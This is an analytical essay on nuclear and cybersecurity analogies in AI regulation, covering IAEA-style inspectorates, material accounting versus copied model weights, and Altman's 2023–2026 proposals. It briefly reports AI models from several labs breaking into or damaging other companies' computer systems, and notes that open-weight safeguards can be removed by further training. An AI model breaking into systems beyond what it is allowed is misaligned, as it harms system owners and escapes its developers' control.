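# Nuclear and cybersecurity comparisons in arguments for regulating AI

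## How arguments by comparison work, and what is borrowed from nuclear and cyber policy

Laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, whereas governments have dealt with nuclear technology since the 1940s and with computer security for several decades. People who want oversight of powerful AI therefore often argue by comparison. They point to an existing rule or institution in one of the older fields and propose a counterpart for AI, such as an international inspectorate, limits on the sale of advanced chips, or licences for the most capable models.

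Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Training a frontier model requires many thousands of specialised chips and an enormous amount of calculation, called compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers also add model safeguards by training their models to refuse harmful requests and using filters to block dangerous answers. These are unrelated to nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

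### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence that calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, also signed. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed by that day, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

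The sentence ranks AI among other dangers and deliberately recommends no policy. In remarks carried by Techyes' *Ai risk warning 22 word statement google deepmind openai*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would have diluted the message. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people took the risk of extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is, since the signatories did not have to estimate it or show how they reached an estimate.

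Ranking AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war also doesn't determine how to address it. Governments prepare for pandemics by watching for outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines. They try to prevent nuclear war with treaties, hotlines and the threat of retaliation. Someone who accepted the statement could favour either sort of measure for AI, or neither.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks argued that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that future AI systems would call for the same level of effort. If the dangers are of similar size, a similar level of effort seems reasonable. But the remark also suggests that because cooperation on nuclear weapons succeeded, cooperation on AI can too. That inference depends on why nuclear cooperation succeeded. Perhaps it did so because only a few states had the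 bomb, or because each could destroy the others. The size of the danger does not determine whether either condition holds for AI.

### What makes an analogy support its conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an argument from analogy as one that starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they share some further feature. It adds that the premises usually do not make the conclusion certain, but support it to varying degrees.

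In 2007 US forces in Iraq adopted new tactics against the insurgency there, and violence fell sharply. Two years later American planners looked to the same tactics to fight the insurgency in Afghanistan. In this comparison, Iraq is the known case, Afghanistan is the new one, and the shared feature is an insurgency. The conclusion that the tactics will work again follows only if they worked in Iraq because they suit insurgencies in general. Many accounts of the war attribute much of the fall in violence to Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda at about the same time. If those accounts are right, the planners needed to know whether Afghanistan had anything like those tribes, and the presence of insurgents in both countries was weak evidence that the tactics would work again. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, gives this as a case in which a simple list of similarities and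 differences might have shown why the tactics would do less well the second time.

The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations run between the two cases (both countries had insurgents), while vertical relations run between the properties within one case (the tactics worked in Iraq *because* of something). According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, Paul Bartha objected that Hesse's theory, like common sense, relies too heavily on horizontal relations. Bartha's own model focuses on how the shared properties connect to the property the arguer wants to carry over.

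This matters for AI because public argument about the nuclear comparison is nearly all horizontal, with one side listing ways AI resembles nuclear technology and the other listing ways it does not. There is also a psychological reason to distrust comparisons that feel natural. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that once people notice a structure common to two cases, they project whatever else belongs to that structure in the familiar case onto the unfamiliar one. These projections are only candidates that someone still has to check.

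### How leaders use history

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied the US decisions on Vietnam in 1965 and concluded that leaders use analogies to process information and make choices, not only to sell decisions they have already made. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes this use of history as a way to understand and evaluate a new situation and to predict the results of an action. If analogies shape decisions in this way, their logic is worth checking.

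The three precedents in the subtitle of Khong's book show how much the choice of comparison can affect a decision. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave way to Hitler and later faced a larger war. In Korea, American intervention preserved the South. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the French army lost its decisive battle in Vietnam itself. An adviser who saw Vietnam as another Korea was already leaning strongly towards intervention before anyone discussed troop numbers, and one who saw another Dien Bien Phu was leaning strongly against it.

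Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard offered a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book about how officials use and misuse history. They advised officials to start by separating what they know about the situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody brings up a precedent, officials should write down how it resembles the present case and how it differs. According to Donato, May's rule of thumb was that a group needed to talk further if it could not name at least three similarities and three differences. The book's model of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful, but the likeness between a sudden American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. That comparison drew its force from surprise, which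 was part of the plan for the strike.

Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change your mind, which they called Alexander's question. In 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. At a meeting of government advisers, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what new data would lead them to reconsider mass vaccination. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, and the pandemic never came. The viruses were similar, but that did not establish that the new one would spread as the old one had.

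May's rule is a useful brake, but AI and nuclear technology satisfy it easily. Both can serve peaceful and military ends, both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, and both matter to the balance of power. On the other side, AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes much faster. That makes three of each, and it is still impossible to say whether any particular nuclear rule would work for AI. The missing step is the vertical one, and four questions bring it in:

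1. What exactly is the speaker comparing? "Nuclear" might mean a bomb, a reactor or a treaty.
2. Which feature carries the argument? This is the feature that made the original policy work, or made it necessary.
3. Does AI have that feature?
4. Does the proposed policy depend on it?

The last question is easy to forget, but answering it can show that a policy is worth adopting even if the comparison used to support it is poor. A rule that companies must report serious accidents may help a regulator learn even if AI has little in common with reactors, because people learn from accidents in most industries. By contrast, an inspectorate that works by counting material would suit AI only if AI involved material that inspectors could count.

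### Three nuclear sources and three from computer security

People have compared AI to many things besides nuclear technology and computer security. Matthijs Maas's review of the field for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, catalogues 55 analogies in five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). Maas does not think any of the terms is strictly right or wrong. But whether a policymaker describes AI as a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology" may shape the resulting policy, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a similar complaint about an "analogy trap", in which each analogy makes a different kind of law seem natural: product liability for a tool, safety regulation for infrastructure, and online platform rules for an intermediary.

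The word "nuclear" also covers at least three bodies of experience. The history of nuclear weapons is about rival states, and includes the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first bombs, as well as deterrence theory and arms-control treaties. Nuclear safeguards are about fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Inspectors can keep accounts of this material because it is hard to make and possible to measure. Power-plant safety is about preventing accidents and involves no enemy. The operator has to convince a regulator that the plant is safe enough, and may do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of the parts and steps that lead to it.

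Computer security divides in a similar way. Much of it deals with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in products that an attacker can exploit. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. A second branch protects valuable data from thieves. For an AI company, the most valuable data may be the weights of its best model. The third branch concerns offensive capability, the tools and skills for breaking into other people's systems. Governments use such tools and also restrict them, for instance through export controls, which require a licence to transfer goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons.

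These sources can support conflicting recommendations. An admirer of the Manhattan Project may want the government to build powerful AI before a rival does, while an admirer of the IAEA may want inspectors in everyone's facilities, and both will say that AI is like nuclear technology. In computer security, people who find product flaws customarily share what they know with those who can fix them, whereas protecting data mostly means letting as few people as possible access it. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, resembles a product flaw, while copying a model's weights is data theft. An "AI security" policy will be hard to assess unless it specifies which of these problems it addresses.

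### Where AI is the risk itself

Some arguments for restricting AI do not rely on comparison. An AI model that can find vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them is itself a cyber risk. Claude Mythos, one of two Anthropic models on which the US government placed export controls in June 2026, is an example. The case for restricting such a model depends on evidence of what it can do and who could do the same without it.

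Arguments for regulating AI often mix comparisons with claims about what people might do with AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, though not its physics, but its examples of the danger are automated cyberattacks and the design of new pathogens, which are possible uses of AI. The 2023 statement also does both. It sets AI beside pandemics, but Hendrycks's own list of dangers included using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, in which case AI would cause the pandemic (Bova, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). Nuclear risk from AI can be literal too, if a model helps someone build a weapon or a government gives it a part in launch decisions, but most nuclear arguments about AI are not about these risks.

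The distinction changes what an advocate has to do. When the risk is literal, tests of the model can largely answer the third question, and existing law on hacking or biological weapons may already apply. Advocates tend to return to comparison when they discuss remedies. A model's ability to break into computers does not show that rules for hacking tools will suit it, since most of its users may be asking for help with ordinary work such as spreadsheets.

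### Hatz's defence of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison and is more favorable to it than most of its critics are. It reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. A work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that argued for extending existing international law to cover particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. Because of the last exclusion, the sample omits much of the work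 on the literal risks of AI in weapons.

The works fall into four problem areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 through the first attempts at control, for hints about a technology still taking shape. Others deal with strategy between rival powers. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements, often using the IAEA as a model. The newest group looks at domestic safety regulation and is the most optimistic, because its authors think AI regulators can adapt methods that already work for reactors and aircraft.

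Hatz lists the differences that critics of the analogy usually cite. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private actors play a large part in developing it, experts disagree about its risks, and its course is fast and uncertain. Hatz replies that much of the literature does not need the two fields to be closely alike. The nuclear past supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry over AI, and warnings about what failed or what would fail if tried with AI. It also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. After 1945, serious officials proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities, so an equally bold plan for AI need not sound absurd.

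The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the heuristic role of analogies, which is to suggest ideas, from their justificatory role, which is to give reasons for believing something. Hatz's answer to the critics is right about the heuristic role, which includes suggesting concepts and bold options, because an idea may come from anywhere.

An idea borrowed from another field needs support beyond the comparison itself. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which rivals would refrain from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The borrowed concept makes the proposal easier to think about, but it is not evidence that the threat would deter anyone.

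Warnings are a harder case, because a warning is a reason for believing something. One of Hatz's examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement US dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. This requires no general likeness between AI and the bomb, only that today's rivals see such a scheme as the Soviet Union saw the plan. That is again the vertical relation described in *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*. Where the lesson is that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, the argument rests on the differences between the two, and Hatz has agreed with the critics more than answered them.

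The sample also favours defenders of the nuclear comparison. Hatz selected works whose authors set out to learn from the nuclear field, so it is unsurprising that they found it useful. The review mentions several of the sharpest criticisms, which appeared in magazines and newspapers, but does not count them among the 43 works.

Still, the critics list these differences without tying them to a particular policy. The large role of private companies is a serious problem for a treaty that binds only states, but much less of one for a licensing system, since private companies run most American reactors under licence. Software is hard to detect, which is a problem for inspectors who must find hidden models but hardly affects a rule that requires companies to report their own accidents. The differences matter most when someone proposes to copy a nuclear institution more or less whole. Even within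 Hatz's sample, most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA as a model.

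## An international inspectorate for AI modelled on the IAEA

Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an international body like the IAEA several times since 2023, but its proposed powers have varied considerably. He first wanted it to inspect AI companies and restrict what they released. Under some later proposals, it would only set standards or help governments coordinate. The IAEA is a useful precedent for only some of these powers, because it has never had the others.

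### Altman's proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a successful precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. That month Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, developed the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which discusses future AI far more capable than human experts. They thought the world would probably need an international authority over every project above some threshold of capability or compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely companies deployed their systems, and regulate how they secured them. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Projects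 below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

The three founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree, backed by the new organisation's power, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

Altman returned to the subject at a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that the world might need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and that the body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) and Outlook India's longer *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) mention coordination and speed in their accounts of the speech, but no inspections, audits or limits on deployment.

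Altman had left open who would lead an international AI body until May 2026, when OpenAI backed one led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. Its members would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. In June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), writing that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when needed.

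On 1 July Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards, impartially analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. The IAEA was now one of three models, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The new element was access to the technology as a reward, which a country would presumably lose if it broke the rules. Altman did not explain how anyone would detect a breach. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the companies' offer only if the resulting standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them.

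The idea of enforcement came back in October, when Altman described three possible futures for the industry to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. In the first, a body like the IAEA would enforce safety standards. In the second, the main laboratories would merge into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, one company would get far enough ahead to deprive all the others of computing power. Altman favoured the IAEA-like body, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. But he conceded that it would take large-scale coordination and that OpenAI was not currently in a position to give ground to competitors.

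The latest version, Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, has the most ambitious rule of all but no inspectorate. AI companies would agree how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had adequate protections before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

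### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and its statute came into force in 1957. Its two jobs under the statute are to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. It can inspect only where a state has agreed. Its early inspections mostly covered particular reactors and batches of fuel that one country had supplied to another.

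The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, greatly expanded inspection through a bargain. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, those members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and gained a claim to assistance with it.

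A non-nuclear member first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and sends updates as the material moves or changes form. Inspectors visit the declared sites. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure the material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the agency's analysts then compare the state's reports with what inspectors collected and with other material such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. They reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

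If inspectors find a breach, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 states. The board can call on the state to remedy the breach, withdraw the agency's assistance, and report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

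The IAEA has considerably less power than the international AI authority OpenAI called for in 2023. It cannot license a reactor or shut one down, and its safety standards are mostly advice to national regulators. An authority that could restrict the deployment of a model would resemble a national regulator with worldwide jurisdiction, which the nuclear field has never had.

The two schemes also differ in whom they would inspect. Compulsory nuclear safeguards apply to countries without the bomb, while the five nuclear powers voluntarily open only some of their civilian plants. OpenAI's threshold would cover the most advanced projects, which are mainly in the United States and China. A treaty modelled closely on the NPT would exempt these two countries and require inspections everywhere else. If it didn't exempt them, a breach by either would go to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

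Altman's forum of July 2026 borrows a different part of the nuclear arrangement. It offers access to the technology in exchange for obeying the rules, much as the NPT offers help with peaceful nuclear technology. This gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join, though its strength depends on what they could get elsewhere. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best. Access to AI may therefore be a weaker incentive than nuclear help, since countries can't download reactors.

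### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors in throughout the 1980s. They checked its declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha. The outside world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. The earlier inspectors had been checking the accuracy of Iraq's declarations and had little practical means of finding out what Iraq had omitted.

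The agency's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each country can choose to sign. It requires governments to declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take swabs from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

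In North Korea, the inspectors did catch a discrepancy. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times and might have a hidden stock. North Korea refused to open two sites that might have settled the question, and in 1993 the Board of Governors reported the country to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the agency in 1994, as Quartz recounts in an article on OpenAI's first proposal. A deal with the United States kept some inspectors in the country until 2002, when the government expelled them. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

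Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, nevertheless call the agency's nuclear safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception, and credit the agency with helping to reverse several violations. That assessment seems fair, but the two failures still matter for AI because both could easily recur. A government or company might train a model in an undeclared data centre, or inspectors might report a dangerous system and see the major powers do nothing.

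### Why plutonium has a balance sheet and a model does not

Some of the IAEA's methods would work in any industry. Its accounting depends on the physics of nuclear material. At intervals a plant closes its books and measures everything it holds, and the inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If measurements were perfect and nobody had stolen anything, the answer would be zero, apart from small losses that engineers can estimate, such as radioactive decay. But real measurements have errors. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kg between two stocktakings and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is also 8 kg. A shortfall of that size could therefore come from the theft of a significant quantity or from measurement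 error alone.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger than this suggests. Suppose 1% is the standard deviation of the result, so that errors of 8 kg are common. If inspectors want to catch a real theft 95% of the time and raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, they can rely on detecting only losses of at least about 3.3 standard deviations, or 26 kg, which is more than three significant quantities. Larger plants have larger errors, so enough plutonium for more bombs could be missing without being reliably detected.

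For this reason the agency supplements the balance with seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking. At most power reactors the problem hardly arises, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Since nuclear inspectors manage with imperfect measurements, it would be unreasonable to reject an AI inspectorate merely because its measurements would also be imperfect.

Model weights pose a different difficulty. The formula works because stolen material is no longer in the plant, but someone who steals a model copies it and leaves the original in place. The table compares a theft of plutonium with a theft of weights, assuming exact measurements.

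| | Plutonium plant | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 1 copy of the weights |
| Recorded receipts | 800 kg | 0 |
| Recorded shipments | 784 kg | 0 |
| Closing stock | 108 kg | 1 copy of the weights |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |
| What happened | A thief removed 8 kg | A thief copied the weights |

The company's books still balance exactly after a theft, and better instruments would not help. Stealing a model is also much easier than stealing nuclear material. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. Nuclear materials, by contrast, have measurable signatures, and Afina and Lewis note that routine inspections can detect the tiniest traces.

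Inspectors could still confirm that a company was running the model version it had declared by computing a digital fingerprint of the file. But the fingerprint would not show how many other copies exist, and even slight retraining would change it. Inspectors could also check the company's security by examining records of who had opened the file and how much data had left the building. Good security makes theft less likely, but these checks cannot show afterwards that nothing was stolen. Chips are more like plutonium in this respect because a stolen chip leaves an empty slot, and many proposals for AI treaties count chips instead of models for that reason.

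This objection rules out an "IAEA for AI" whose inspectors would have to track every copy of a dangerous model. It is a much weaker objection to OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which was mainly about auditing developers and testing their systems. Inspectors doing that work would need access and a standard to test against.

Setting a standard for inspectors to apply is also difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries might ideally restrict dangerous projects through international approval of safety cases like those for nuclear reactors. But it describes the science of AI safety as too undeveloped for this, so it mostly analyses how to verify limits on training compute. An inspector can check such a limit without knowing whether the model is safe, but a model that complies may still be dangerous.

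### Krawec's test of the IAEA's tools

Most of the argument about an "IAEA for AI" concerns the institution as a whole, but Krawec examines the IAEA's methods individually and does not argue for or against a new agency. The study looks at 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and seeks a counterpart to each in model development or compute control. Krawec rates each tool's feasibility by its technical difficulty, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. The study discusses three tools in detail, one rated high, one medium and one low.

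The Open Source Information System, a database of public information about nuclear programmes, receives the high rating. Software searches for chosen keywords and twice a day adds news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, labelled by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then confirm or discard the entries. A version for AI could collect model releases, research papers, patents and shipping records for computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

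Voluntary reporting gets the medium rating. Countries can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already do something comparable when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec would like them to add cases of misuse, the outside audits they take part in, and specific results of red teaming, in which testers try to break a system, with the company's permission, to find its weaknesses. Companies would have to be willing, though Krawec thinks the prospect of stricter legislation might persuade them.

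The physical inventory listing is the tool with the low rating. A nuclear plant must submit this itemised account of the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material it holds, and the listing is used in the material balance. Krawec's version for AI lists hardware, including chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Companies would submit it in confidence, much as countries do to the IAEA. Krawec thinks the idea is sound, but it requires an authority that can compel companies to report, and no such authority exists.

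These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how much cheating it would uncover. At the IAEA, public information and voluntary reports are valuable largely because analysts can compare them with compulsory declarations and inspectors' observations. If a scientific paper describes work at a laboratory that the government never declared, the mismatch is a warning. Analysts with only an AI database would have no declarations to check it against. They could still find a surprising data centre or a pattern in reported accidents, and since the database would be cheap, it seems worth building. But the two tools that are easiest to adopt for AI are supplements, and the tool that the rest of the system depends on needs an agency that does not yet exist.

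Krawec recommends copying the IAEA's use of overlapping sources. Public information, companies' disclosures and third-party checks could each expose errors in the others, and this method doesn't depend on inspecting radioactive material. Krawec also wants formal standards for AI verification, without which inspectors would have nothing to compare their findings with.

### Where to draw the line between peaceful and harmful AI

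Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accept that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both require scarce physical inputs, but they see no other important similarities. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so outsiders can tell a civilian programme from a military one. AI has no such boundary, because a model that helps chemists find a new drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

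Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that the nuclear line was never so clear. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where it lay. Governments worked it out through political, legal and technical negotiation and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

The history supports Röhrlich's view. France separates plutonium from spent fuel on an industrial scale to make new fuel for its reactors. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3–5% typical of reactor fuel can also enrich it to the 90% suitable for a bomb, and the long dispute with Iran was largely about how far it should be allowed to enrich. The boundary between civilian and military uses that Klyman and Piliero describe as a fact of physics is partly a product of diplomacy, so the lack of a natural boundary in AI does not rule out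 an agreed one.

But the nuclear negotiators could agree on a percentage, and an inspector could then test a sample against it. Negotiators on AI would need a similar measure. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability, according to Constantin. This might distinguish more capable models from less capable ones, but the same model could still receive both the request for the drug and the request for the neurotoxin. An AI agency could probably enforce a limit on capability if countries agreed on a measure, but it could not certify that a model was peaceful, which is roughly what the IAEA's inspectors do for a stock of uranium.

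Military AI raises a related difficulty, because the NPT lets the nuclear powers keep their weapons away from inspectors, and countries with AI in their armed forces will want the same exemption. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that some international AI agreements can be verified in workable ways, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

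### Private developers and open models

Klyman and Piliero report that private firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. They argue that this is one reason methods designed for a handful of states will fail.

In the nuclear system, a government signs the agreement with the IAEA, and its national laws then oblige private companies to keep records and admit inspectors. The same could work for AI if the governments concerned passed such laws, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it looks and matters less than the willingness of a few governments.

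OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, Long Yue reports. It would support independent assessors who work inside the companies, though the founders disagree about whether it should test models itself. Assessors inside a company might learn more about a model than an international inspector on a brief visit. But membership appears to be voluntary, and North Korea showed how little an inspectorate can do once a member decides to leave.

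Open-weight models are harder to fit into any version of the scheme. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer has published a model's weights, very little can stop their spread, and that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards with some further training. Nuclear inspectors can check the same plutonium every year, but an AI inspectorate would have to judge a model before its release, because afterwards there would be too many copies to inspect.

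Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict behaviour than the technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a Cold War agreement that kept American and Soviet ships from dangerous manoeuvres near each other. They also think parts of the Biological Weapons Convention could serve as a model, although no agency carries out inspections under it. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention, and that the world found out from defectors. Somebody also needs to check that promises about behaviour are kept, and secret misuse of an AI model may be even harder to detect than a secret laboratory.

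### Disagreement about the danger

Afina and Lewis also object that the nuclear system grew out of a fear that everyone shared after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapons did. They wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI, and that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms already under way. They preferred a national regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with products released in stages, and an international body that would collect evidence, like the UN's climate panel.

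The evidence has changed since then. According to Long Yue, by October 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into or damaged computer systems, some of them belonging to other companies. These incidents did real harm and show that developers do not fully control their models. They don't settle whether AI could cause extinction, which governments still disagree about.

Röhrlich doubts that fear explains the IAEA, and finds it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time thought the spread inevitable, and the first international authority came more than a decade later, after failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946. Eisenhower also had other motives for his proposal, which made nuclear technology look legitimate despite its risks, turned public attention from bombs to power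 stations, and helped the United States shape the postwar order.

If Röhrlich is right, an AI agency might need only a powerful government that saw an advantage in founding it, rather than a shared view of the danger. OpenAI openly appeals to Washington on these grounds. In September 2026 it argued that the United States would either shape the global framework for AI or watch a fragmented one take hold, according to The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026).

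The US government has so far refused. At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for international safety standards, and Amodei also asked for better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. But China also hopes to build an alternative set of institutions for AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China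 divide* (2026), so it is unlikely to join a body led by the United States. The IAEA was proposed in 1953 by an American president who had to win over other governments, whereas the 2026 proposal comes from a company whose own government opposes it.

The nuclear inspection system was also slow to develop. The IAEA's statute came into force almost four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the NPT thirteen years after that. The Additional Protocol followed only in 1997, after Iraq had exposed the weakness of the earlier inspections. In New Delhi, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. If that is roughly right, an AI agency that developed at the IAEA's pace would still be negotiating its first inspections when the systems it was meant for arrived.

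## Controlling AI chips like bomb material

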